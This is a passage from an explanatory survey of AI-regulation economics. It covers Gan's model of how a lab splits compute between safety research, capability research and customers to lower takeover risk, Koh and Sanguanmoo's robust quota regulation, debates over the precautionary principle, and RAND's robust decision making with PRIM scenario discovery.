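Gan assumed the shares. He took the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example", after saying it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The figures are judgments, and Gan says that results built on them are not estimates. A lower case starts from 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's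 guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

The evidence is weakest for $\sigma$, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessors could reduce the 75% risk to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan chooses $\sigma$ so that a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff during which safety work continues, produces the same 40%. With this $\sigma$ and the normal safety share, knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months. But the AI Futures Project expected its assessors to reduce risk in other ways, for example by getting companies to use safer designs and withdraw models caught misbehaving. If those measures account for part of the improvement, Gan's $\sigma$ may be too high.

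Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. The calibration also assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of capability development.

### The best allocation when the technology is known

Suppose first that the regulator knows the baseline is correct. If capability research keeps its 50% and the compute for safety comes from customers' share, the budget allows a constant safety share of 14.8%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

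Changing the share over time works better. The best customer-funded allocation Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research, then lowers the share in steps until it returns to 5% halfway through capability development. The probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and no capability arrives late. Early safety research protects against nearly all of the hazard still to come. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has little compute and weaker models.

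In the lower case, the same approach cuts the probability from 25% to just under 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by about 49% in both cases, because Gan gets the lower case by multiplying all hazard by a constant. Comparing the two cases therefore can't show whether a different hazard pattern would favor a different allocation.

The lab could also take compute from capability research. At the constant customer-funded allocation, taking a percentage point from research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because it also gives safety research more time. But it delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, and the effect of this delay on customers depends on how much compute they can use afterward. Half of the lab's compute becomes free when capability research ends. If customers can use all of the freed compute, taking the point from research loses 0.66 units of the service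 index, compared with 0.39 for taking it from customers. If customers can never use more than 45% of the lab's compute, the loss from taking it from research falls to 0.37, which is less than the loss from taking it from customers. Gan puts the dividing line at a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff.

That line depends heavily on untested assumptions. If the value of services levels off faster than the square root implies, or if research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from research can lose less value than taking it from services, however much compute customers can use. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%, but a baseline of 50% may be too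 low for a real lab.

### Thirteen scenarios for safety research

Gan then supposes that the regulator must commit to constant shares before learning how safety research works. The 13 scenarios are the baseline, nine that each change one thing, and three that combine changes. The table shows the results for the 11.5% budget when customers can use all the compute freed at the end. In that case, the chosen allocation is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers.

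| Scenario | What changes | Risk at full speed (%) | Risk under chosen allocation (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 75.00 | 58.05 | 0.00 |
| Quarter productivity | Safety research teaches a quarter as much | 97.92 | 96.75 | 0.00 |
| Half productivity | It teaches half as much | 93.54 | 88.38 | 0.00 |
| Higher productivity | It teaches 1.5 times as much | 51.11 | 30.71 | 0.00 |
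| Rising productivity | Productivity triples during the takeoff | 77.93 | 62.49 | 0.00 |
| Partial transfer | The earliest knowledge loses half its protection by the end | 87.37 | 77.08 | 0.00 |
| Absolute safety compute | Learning grows with the amount of safety compute as well as its share | 59.22 | 35.23 | 0.00 |
| Capability spillover | Safety work also advances capability | 75.00 | 58.68 | 5.44 |
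| Small continuing hazard | A quarter of the final state risk persists after the takeoff | 95.60 | 84.68 | 0.00 |
| Continuing hazard | All of the final state risk persists | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0.00 |
| Combination 1 | Weak productivity, partial transfer, spillover | 98.64 | 98.06 | 0.24 |
| Combination 2 | Half productivity, rising productivity, partial transfer | 96.71 | 94.46 | 0.00 |
| Combination 3 | Absolute safety compute, spillover | 59.22 | 36.18 | 5.90 |

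Regret here is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen allocation minus the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the scenario could have achieved, in percentage points. Gan searched 11,804 combinations of constant shares, spaced half a percentage point apart. A regulator who commits in advance must choose a combination that respects the service budget and the 12-month limit in all 13 scenarios, while one who knows the scenario only has to respect them in that scenario.

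The next table gives the chosen shares and regrets for three budgets. Its last column shows the lowest worst-case regret possible if capability research must stay at 50%.

| Budget | Research / safety / customers (%) | Worst regret, all 13 | Largest regret in the ten without spillover | Worst regret if only customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers can use all freed compute** | | | | |
| 11.5% | 50.0 / 14.5 / 35.5 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 5.90 |
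| 34.5% | 49.5 / 30.5 / 20.0 | 6.52 | 0.28 | 6.69 |
| 69.1% | 36.5 / 41.5 / 22.0 | 7.78 | 0.17 | 10.65 |
| **Customers can use at most 45%** | | | | |
| 11.5% | 41.0 / 14.0 / 45.0 | 4.86 | 0.15 | 8.92 |
| 34.5% | 29.5 / 27.0 / 43.5 | 7.37 | 0.10 | 13.37 |
| 69.1% | 21.5 / 41.0 / 37.5 | 8.36 | 0.17 | 23.58 |

Without spillover, committing in advance loses at most 0.28 points. Gan repeated the exercise with 12 variants of the calibration, and the largest regret without spillover was 1.13 points, in a variant with a nine-month takeoff. With spillover, regrets in those variants ranged from 7.2 to 10.7 points.

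### Why spillover accounts for nearly all the regret

If safety work does not advance capability, its productivity has no effect on when each capability arrives or on what customers receive. The regulator therefore knows in advance which allocations the budget allows, and only has to find the one with the lowest risk. In Gan's ten scenarios without spillover, the level of risk varies greatly, but the ranking of allocations by risk barely changes. For example, more productive safety research makes nearly every allocation safer without changing which is safest. The equations imply that the set of allowed allocations is known in advance, but the stable ranking is a numerical finding and could fail in scenarios Gan did not try.

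At the smallest budget, when customers can use all freed compute, the chosen allocation has zero regret, to two decimal places, in all ten scenarios. This makes it a no-regret policy in the strict sense, for those scenarios and the allocations compared. Maximin would also select it, and so would expected value, whatever probabilities people assigned to the scenarios. People can therefore agree on the allocation even if they disagree about which scenario is true.

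In the spillover scenarios, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute. This speeds up the takeoff only slightly. A rough calculation from Gan's formulas suggests that with 14.5% of compute in safety, the spillover would end the takeoff about six days earlier. But customers would get both better models and the compute freed at the end of the takeoff sooner, which recovers about a third of the service budget. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use those savings to raise safety research's share to roughly 19 or 20%. The committed regulator can't do this, because that share would exceed the budget in the ten scenarios without spillover.

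Gan therefore measures regret against allocations that the committed regulator was not allowed to choose. The 5.90 points mainly measure how much the regulator loses by having to stay within budget in every scenario, and most of them would probably disappear if the benchmark included only allocations that meet the budget in all 13 scenarios.

### Changing Gan's scenario set

When customers can use all freed compute, dropping the three spillover scenarios would not change the choice at the smallest budget, because the chosen allocation has no regret in the other ten scenarios. At the larger budgets the shares might move slightly, but choosing again could reduce the largest regret by at most 0.28 points. Leaving out spillover therefore mostly changes how well the winner appears to perform, unlike leaving out power concentration in the invented table, which changed the winner.

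Dropping the ten scenarios without spillover would have a much larger effect, because the regulator could then choose a safety share of roughly 19 or 20%. Gan finds that learning whether spillover exists would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero at this budget. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90.

The difference arises because the lab must be able to sustain the allocation in every scenario. The scenario in which safety research is hardest to sustain therefore limits the safety share, however unlikely that scenario is. Gan includes no scenario in which safety work slows capability research, for instance by leading researchers to abandon fast methods that are hard to monitor. Adding one would make extra safety research harder to sustain and could push the safety share below 14.5%.

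There is also good reason to treat spillover as the normal case. The AI Futures Project, whose judgments supply Gan's baseline risk, expects most research to mix safety and capability work. When it projected the effects of a 25% minimum for safety compute, it assumed that this work would advance capability as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on capability research, the same one-fifth ratio as in Gan's spillover scenarios. The near-zero regrets come from scenarios without spillover, so the regrets of 5 to 8 points are more relevant to a real commitment.

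Spillover would be difficult to measure. Gan's comparison assumes a free and perfect test, but the AI Futures Project thinks regulators will struggle to separate safety from capability research because companies know much more about their own work. It suggests requiring companies to publish how they use their safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the whole cost while sharing the results with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum share of around 5% and increase it to perhaps 25% once the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress. A regulator who can adjust the share has less need to set it correctly in advance.

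### Uncertainty about customers

Gan solves the problem twice, once assuming customers can use all the freed compute and once assuming they can use at most 45%. At the smallest budget, the chosen research share is 50% under the first assumption and 41% under the second. This is a bigger change than any of the 13 scenarios causes, yet the scenario set does not include this uncertainty.

Suppose the regulator doesn't know how much compute customers will be able to use and must stay within the budget either way. By Gan's cost figures, cutting research from 50% to 41% and giving the nine points to safety would cost more than 5 index units if customers could use the freed compute, which is over the budget of 3.6. The regulator would probably have to keep research at 50% and take the compute for safety from customers, because this costs the same in both cases. The worst regret would then be 8.92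 points, about 50% more than the 5.90 that Gan reports when customers can use all the compute.

Gan gives another example of how much depends on what happens after the takeoff. In one version of the model, customers return to 45% of compute at the end, even though they could use more. The best allocation that changes its shares once then cuts research to 2% halfway through and gives customers 93%. Risk falls to 38.6%, compared with 52.1% when customers receive the freed compute at the end, but this improvement is an artifact of the 45% assumption. The nearly stalled lab, with 93% of compute going to customers, appears to serve them better than a finished lab that gives them 45%. Delay therefore counts as a benefit to customers, and the regulator can use that apparent gain to make room for more safety.

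### Small regret and high risk

An allocation can have little or no regret and still leave catastrophe likely. In the scenario where all of the final state risk persists, Gan's choice has a 99.25% probability of catastrophe but zero regret, because the informed regulator could do no better with the same budget and constant shares.

Measuring regret in percentage points can also hide losses when catastrophe is nearly certain. In the scenario that combines weak productivity, partial transfer and spillover, regret is only 0.24 points, but the informed regulator would have raised the chance of survival from 1.94% to 2.18%, a relative improvement of about 12%. In the scenario with the largest regret in percentage points, the chance of survival would have risen from 63.8% to 69.7%, a relative improvement of about 9%. If Gan had measured regret in cumulative hazard, the scenario that adds only spillover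 would have the largest regret in the table. Gan recognizes that this measure could rank allocations differently.

Regret also depends on the starting level of risk. If the hazard in every scenario is scaled down to match the 25% case and the allocations stay the same, the largest regret falls from 5.90 to about 2.2 points. It still occurs in the scenario that adds only spillover.

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), replaces the goal of small regret with a guarantee. The regulator must keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of roughly 1% and delay no capability by more than 12 months, for every level of safety productivity it cannot rule out.

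Such a promise is possible only if safety research is productive enough. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must halve it about 5.8 times. If the lab put all its compute into safety research and productivity matched the fitted value, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, of the fitted value, and somewhat more in practice because the lab also needs compute to develop the models.

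At least three of the 13 scenarios fall below this minimum: half productivity, quarter productivity, and the combination of weak productivity, partial transfer and spillover. Combination 2 may also fall below it, since its productivity averages half the fitted value over a full-speed takeoff. Below the minimum, no allocation is enough to keep the promise. Minimax regret still selects an allocation, which is useful if the regulator has to act anyway, but it does not show that the result is unacceptable.

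Where the guarantee is possible, the lab can meet it by devoting all its compute to safety at first and then repeating its original development path several months late. By then it has more compute, so development takes a smaller share and safety research can have the rest. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk is 8% and customers lose 13% of five years of services. That loss is more than thirty times the budget in Gan's main regret exercise, although the two papers may not value the years after the takeoff in the same way. The amount the regulator lets customers lose affects risk far more than the choice among allocations under a fixed budget, which differ by only a few points of regret.

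### Limits of the model

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint with no published peer review. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. Recalculating every allocation at lower numerical precision changed none of the choices. These checks reduce the chance of a computing error but can't show that the assumed hazards resemble real ones.

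Restricting the regulator to constant shares raises risk more than not knowing the scenario does. In the baseline, the best constant customer-funded allocation leaves a risk of 57.7%, while the one that starts with a large safety share and then reduces it leaves 51.0%. That 6.7-point difference exceeds the worst regret in the main case, which is 5.90 points. Gan's regret measure doesn't include this difference, because the informed regulator in the benchmark must also use constant shares. Measured against the best time-varying allocation, the chosen allocation would have a regret of about 7 points in the baseline instead of zero. The half-point spacing of the shares also matters, since the constant allocation on Gan's list leaves 0.37 points more risk than the best one off the list. This is more than the 0.28 points that Gan reports as the largest regret without spillover.

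Only the 12-month limit represents a rival, and it doesn't affect the choices. None of the allocations in the two main cases delays any capability by more than about five months, and Gan reports that the limit never excluded an allocation that the budget allowed. A real rival would respond to the lab's choices. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at only four to eight months. It expects China to take a year to catch up after a US halt, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A lab that slows down but keeps releasing models would still give China something to copy. Publishing safety research could do the same if it also advances capability.

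Competition within one country could matter just as much. The AI Futures Project's example assumes three frontier companies, whereas Gan assigns the whole 75% risk to one lab that obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that choose between speed and safety while competing to build AGI. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that same size. A regulator who changed how one firm used its compute would therefore have to consider how the others would respond, which Gan's model does not include.

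Gan's regret also counts only the risk of catastrophe. In the licensing example, a policy could have regret because it gave up benefits in a world without catastrophe. Here the budget limits the lost services, but regret doesn't include them. If Gan added a scenario with no danger, every allocation would have zero probability of catastrophe and therefore zero regret, even though customers had given up services for nothing. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could not change the recommendation by adding that scenario and would have to argue for a smaller budget.

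Finally, all 13 scenarios cover only loss of human control, not misuse or concentration of power, and they share the same underlying hazards. They differ in how safety research works and in whether the danger continues after the takeoff. At the smallest budget, the allocation that takes compute from customers leaves them with about a fifth less than before, while the lab's own capability research continues at full speed. Someone worried about a few companies gaining too much power might count that as a harm.

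## Worst-case regulation when the developer knows more than the regulator

The lab in Gan's model follows the regulator's orders and has no private information. Real developers have their own aims and usually see test results before any official does. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control such a firm without knowing what it might learn. They propose letting the firm develop freely up to a hard quota and adjusting the quota as the regulator's own evidence changes.

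### The regulator's problem

In the model, a technology is either safe or harmful, and the firm and the regulator start with the same probability that it is safe. The firm can raise the technology's level but cannot lower it again. The level might stand for the amount of research, the computing power used in training or the number of users. Each increase benefits the public if the technology is safe and hurts the public if it is harmful.

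The regulator first announces a tax for every level at which the firm might stop, and how those taxes will respond to her own evidence. A tax can be zero, negative (a subsidy) or so large that it amounts to a ban. The firm then decides whether to take part. As it develops the technology, it sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more, and it keeps deciding whether to stop. When it stops, both sides receive their payoffs. Tax revenue doesn't count toward the regulator's payoff, since she could return it to the public.

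If $v$ is the public's payoff, the firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex and $g(0)=0$. The firm therefore gives gains at least as much weight relative to losses as the public does. This assumption covers a firm that bears only part of the harm it causes, one that captures an outsized share of the benefits, and one racing rivals.

A learning process is a full description of what the firm might find out and when. The regulator chooses the tax rule $\phi$ that solves

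$$\max_{\phi}\ \min_{F,\,U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(\mu_\ell,\ell)\big]$$

where $F$ is the firm's learning process, $U$ is its preferences, $\ell$ is the level at which it stops and $\mu_\ell$ is the probability it then gives to the technology being safe. $V$ is the public's expected payoff at that level and probability.

This is maximin, the rule that picks the option with the best worst case, but it considers the worst case only over learning processes and preferences. The regulator still averages over whether the technology is safe, so she needs a probability that it is dangerous, which AI experts dispute. She doesn't need probabilities for what the firm will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100, but their model assumes that the regulator and firm initially agree on the risk.

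### How a little learning can hurt

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the model works. A firm can withhold a new AI model, release it to a limited group or release it fully. The firm values the benefits as much as the public does but bears only a quarter of the harm.

| | Public, if safe | Public, if harmful | Firm, if safe | Firm, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
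| Limited release | 10 | −4 | 10 | −1 |
| Full release | 20 | −64 | 20 | −16 |

Both sides start by giving the model a 50% chance of being safe. At those odds, limited release is worth 3 to the public on average, and full release is worth −22. The firm expects 4.5 from limited release and 2 from full release, so without further information it chooses limited release even if nobody regulates it.

Now suppose that after the limited release the firm runs a private test, which every safe model passes and 40% of harmful models fail. A pass raises the probability of safety to 62.5%. The firm prefers full release at anything above 60%, whereas the regulator would want at least 6/7, about 86%. A firm whose model passes therefore goes ahead, and the public's average payoff is

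$$0.5(20) - 0.3(64) - 0.2(4) = -10$$

The test gave the firm accurate information and lowered the public's average payoff from 3 to −10. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for this situation, in which the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator would stop if she had the same evidence. The worst possible test in this example catches only a third of harmful models, which leaves the firm barely willing to continue and gives the public an average payoff of −12.

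They show that when regulation is not robust, the worst learning process is generally one in which bad news could arrive at any point in development, and each stretch without it makes the firm slightly more confident. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because the firm can treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. If the technology can grow without limit, even a small difference between the firm's and the regulator's attitudes to risk can lead to unlimited losses.

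### Why a quota gives the best guarantee

In the example, the best policy is to ban full release and leave everything below it untaxed. This guarantees the public an average of 3, and no other policy can guarantee more.

No policy can guarantee the regulator more than 3, because the firm might learn only what she learns. In that case, its decisions can depend only on information she already has, whatever taxes she sets. She could do at least as well by choosing the level herself, and her best choice would be limited release, which is worth 3.

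The quota always reaches that ceiling. If the firm develops up to the quota, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, its own information must have made further development unattractive, because no tax discouraged it. The regulator is more cautious than the firm, so with the same information she would want to stop too. For example, if the firm could run the 40% test before any release, it would withhold every model that failed, and the public's average would rise from 3 to 3.8.

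The quota also stops a firm with excellent evidence of safety. Without the quota, a firm whose test after limited release was perfect would fully release every safe model and no harmful one, and the public would get an average of 8 instead of the 3 it gets with the quota. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, neither asking the firm what it knows nor adding a lottery to the rules raises the guarantee. A weakly optimistic firm has an incentive to claim that its evidence is strong.

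### How taxes fail

A tax of 2 on each step up in release is too weak. The firm needs a 68% probability of safety before full release, but a test that catches about 53% of harmful models is enough to reach that, and the public's average falls to −6.1. A tax of 5 on each step is too strong. A firm with no private information would expect only 4.5 from limited release, less than the tax, so it wouldn't release at all and the public would get 0. Taxing only full release at 5 avoids this problem, but the worst case is still only 0.5.

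A tax of about 6.4 on full release raises the firm's threshold to 86%, the same as the regulator's. The public is then guaranteed an average of at least 3, and gets 8 if the firm's test is perfect. In this example, the right tax is better than the quota.

But the regulator can find that tax only if she knows how much the firm values full release. If the firm expected full release to bring it an extra 30 instead of 10, perhaps because it would capture the market, it would pay the tax and release fully without running any test, and the public would get −22. However high the tax, some firm would value full release enough to pay it. So when both the learning process and the firm's preferences are unknown, every policy with the best guarantee must include a hard limit. If the regulator knows the firm's preferences, the quota still gives the best guarantee, but a well-designed tax may match it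 and do better in other cases.

Subsidies below the limit cause a different problem. If the regulator pays the firm 1.5 for a limited release, a firm that already knows its model is harmful gains 0.5 by releasing it instead of losing 1. The guarantee of 3 still holds, but the public loses the benefit of the firm's knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the untaxed quota does at least as well as any other policy with the best guarantee, whatever the firm learns and prefers, as long as the alternatives do not switch back and forth between rewarding and penalizing development. They connect this to a legal review by Hilary Allen, who found that financial regulators had become promoters of the firms in their trial programs.

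### Moving the quota with the evidence

Under a fixed quota, the regulator can't act on what she learns from the limited release. Suppose that release includes a public trial that every safe model passes and 90% of harmful models fail. A pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 91%, so the regulator should permit full release after a pass and keep the quota after a failure. This policy raises the public's guaranteed average from 3 to 5.

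The quota should also depend on what the regulator expects to learn from limited release. If a model has a 25% chance of being safe, limited release loses 0.5 on average when nothing follows it. If limited release were certain to reveal whether the model is safe, it would be worth 2, because she could then allow full release if the model is safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the regulator has no reason to abandon the plan midway. If the firm stops early, she can infer that it has found bad news, so offering easier terms would be a mistake. If it reaches the quota and asks for more, she cannot tell whether it has strong evidence or is only weakly optimistic. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the untaxed quota is the only policy that has the best worst-case guarantee and that she would never want to revise.

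However, the model takes the regulator's evidence as given, but a real firm may control much of it. As in Rosenthal's model of disclosure, a firm could change the quota by choosing which accurate results to share.

Existing policies partly resemble this scheme. Drug companies test a new drug on larger groups as evidence of its safety accumulates. In Britain's "regulatory sandbox" for financial technology, firms try new products for a limited time under lighter rules, then seek approval for a wider release. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. But a sandbox is usually an exemption that firms apply for, while the quota in the model limits every developer. Laws that set training-compute thresholds are also weaker than a quota, because developers that cross a threshold generally face extra duties instead of a ban.

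A follow-up paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds learning that comes from the passage of time. The best guarantee then comes from a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, again adapted to the regulator's evidence. Waiting has a second benefit if it gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. By their own account of weak optimism, however, the absence of disaster supports a higher limit only to the extent that a harmful technology would have revealed itself by now.

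### What if the regulator can rule out some ways of learning?

The scenario set contains every learning process in which the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. Without that restriction, the argument for leaving development untaxed below the quota can fail. The firm might stop too early if an intelligence agency or outside evaluator had good news that the firm lacked. It might also stop too early if it were more cautious than the public, for example because it feared lawsuits. A subsidy might be useful in either case.

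Narrowing the set of possibilities the regulator considers can make it better to have no quota. Suppose the regulator knows that after limited release the firm will learn either nothing or the whole truth. Without a quota, the public's average payoff is 3 if the firm learns nothing and 8 if it learns the truth. With the quota, it is 3 in both cases, so removing the quota can only help.

The quota is valuable only because the firm might rely on a mediocre test. If every safe model passes, the damaging tests are those that catch between a third and five-sixths of harmful models. The firm wouldn't continue after a pass on a weaker test, and after a pass on a stronger one the regulator would want it to continue too. A regulator who could verify the quality of a firm's tests might therefore be able to drop the quota. If she knew the learning process exactly, the best policy could be a tax that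 varies with the level, though Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that the form of the tax would be sensitive to the details of that process.

The minimax regret choice depends on the scenario set in the same way. If the only options are the quota and leaving the firm unregulated, the choice is the quota, because its largest regret is 5, from stopping a firm with a perfect test, while the largest regret of leaving the firm unregulated is at least 15. Once the regulator rules out mediocre tests, leaving the firm unregulated has zero regret and becomes the choice.

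The quota is less sensitive to the disputed probability of danger. If the regulator expects no evidence of her own, limited release remains the right quota for any starting probability of safety between 29% and 86%. People who disagree within that range could accept the same quota. The range is wide because the invented harm figures rise steeply between limited and full release. It might be much narrower for a real technology.

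### Models that assign probabilities to learning

Models that start from a known learning process lead to different advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks over time and look for the pace of adoption with the best expected result. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up later. If damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption. A single rule for all sectors is generally not enough, and Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that their tentative proposal combines a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors. Joshua Gans, in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy*, considers learning that comes from using AI, which generally favors faster adoption because harms come to light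 sooner. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) found that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's 2025 model, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so the best pace depends mainly on whether people learn more from using AI or from waiting. The case for a hard quota instead depends on the regulator being unable to predict what the firm will learn or how much risk it will accept.

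### A legal duty to prepare for the worst

The precautionary principle is a legal form of worst-case reasoning. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They hold that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life requires states to act against threats to life. They claim only that experts generally agree the risk is above zero and that the possible harm is enormous, not that extinction is likely.

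They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still debated. Even if courts accepted it, its effect would depend on how they read it. On a weak reading, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection when delay could do irreversible harm. This removes one argument for inaction, but it doesn't determine which measure to adopt, since reporting rules, a quota and a complete ban could all count as protection. On a strong reading, states must follow maximin. This ranks policies, but it could justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a harm with any probability above zero, and one nearly hopeless scenario could decide the ranking, as in the licensing example.

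The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too, so a rule against taking risks can forbid every option. He accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of the precautions.

John McGinnis, another law professor, objects mainly to the cost of regulation, which he argues gives up large and predictable benefits. The size of those benefits is less predictable than he suggests. According to Furman's *Regulating AI*, estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point per year, which would add between about 1% and 10% to output over ten years. Because these estimates measure productivity, they may miss much of the value of a medical breakthrough. McGinnis's point about cost still holds, but a cost-benefit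 analysis would have to treat both the costs and the benefits of regulation as uncertain.

Regulation can also do harm beyond lost innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that early legislation invites biased enforcement and capture by the regulated industry, and recommends leaving the law to develop through court decisions. This is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for technologies that nobody yet understands, but a weaker reason to rely on courts to prevent extinction, because courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Koh and Sanguanmoo raise a related problem for liability, which is that officials may learn whether a technology is harmful only after letting it reach the level they were trying to prevent.

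### When restriction could be catastrophic

The precautionary argument is simplest when only one policy can end in catastrophe. Suppose allowing advanced AI scores −100 if it causes a disaster, while restricting it scores −10 in the same scenario. If every other outcome is better than −10, restriction is the maximin choice.

Suppose there could also be an epidemic that advanced AI could help to stop, with a score of −20 if AI is available and −100 if it isn't. Both policies then have a worst payoff of −100, so maximin ranks them equally. If the epidemic without AI scored just one point lower, maximin would favor allowing AI. Minimax regret still favors restriction at −100, because its largest regret is 80, compared with 90 for allowing AI, but it would switch if the epidemic without AI scored below −110. The right to life has the same difficulty, since people can also die for lack of a treatment.

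Defenders of precaution can reply that a restriction can be lifted, but extinction is final. This reply is strong when the restriction only delays benefits. Several years of lower economic growth is a serious loss, but later generations can recover from it. Deaths during the delay are irreversible too, so the reply has to depend on the much greater number of lives that extinction would end or prevent. It therefore supports a temporary limit on the most dangerous systems much better than a permanent ban on AI, particularly if the limit exempts medical uses.

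The reply fails if AI might prevent a different extinction, such as one caused by an engineered pathogen. Both policies then risk an irreversible loss, and the choice between them depends on how likely each danger is and how much each policy would reduce it. The quota in the release example also depends on these probabilities. At 50% odds, the regulator should allow full release if its extra benefit exceeds 60, the extra harm it could do. People who disagree about how likely AI is to prevent a catastrophe would therefore disagree about the quota too.

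## Automation incentives tested in thousands of simulated futures

Koh and Sanguanmoo could prove that their quota gives the best guarantee because they kept their model small. A model of a whole economy usually has too many uncertain parts for a proof like that. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts instead use a computer to simulate each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations that make it fail, and then try to improve the policy.

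RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about what models are for. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there. Skeptics at RAND challenged supporters of its combat simulations to use that time to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying the models gave insight rather than predictions. The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models to predict. RDM rests on the idea that a model too uncertain to forecast an outcome can still connect assumptions to consequences, so analysts can use it to find the conditions under which a plan would fail.

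*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward". A conventional analysis starts with a forecast and derives a policy from it. This can end in deadlock if the parties dispute the forecast, or in overconfidence if they all accept it and it turns out to be wrong. In RDM, analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. People who expect different futures can agree on which ones those are, as long as they accept the model.

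### From a proposed policy to a better one

The people with a stake in the decision first agree on the goals, the policies to compare, the uncertain factors and the model that connects them. Suppose a government is considering an automation subsidy. It will call the subsidy a success if incomes grow and inequality stays below a limit. It doesn't know how fast automation will spread or how much more productive each automated task will become. Analysts choose five levels for each factor and simulate the subsidy in all 25 combinations. In this invented example, F marks a failure.

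| Productivity gain | Speed 1 (slow) | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | Speed 5 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (large) | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| 4 | ok | F | ok | ok | ok |
| 3 | ok | ok | ok | F | F |
| 2 | ok | ok | ok | F | F |
| 1 (small) | ok | ok | F | F | F |

Anyone can see that most failures are in the lower right when there are only two factors, but with thirty, analysts need scenario discovery, a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. They often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box around all the simulated futures. It cuts a slice off one edge, choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, and repeats.

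In the table, a slice is an outer row or column. PRIM first removes speed 1 and productivity gain 5, which contain no failures. It then removes speed 2 and productivity gain 4, which excludes the isolated failure where they cross. Finally, it removes speed 3.

| What PRIM has removed | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Share of the box that fails | Share of all failures in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
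| Nothing | 25 | 8 | 32% | 100% |
| Speed 1, gain 5 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| Also speed 2, gain 4 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 88% |
| Also speed 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 75% |

The analyst decides which box to use. The smallest one shows that the subsidy fails if automation spreads at speed 4 or 5 and the productivity gain is 3 or less, but it leaves out two of the eight failures. The box of nine leaves out only one failure but includes two futures in which the subsidy works. The method is called "patient" because real applications usually cut off only a few percent of the cases at a time, so one badly chosen cut has little effect on the result.

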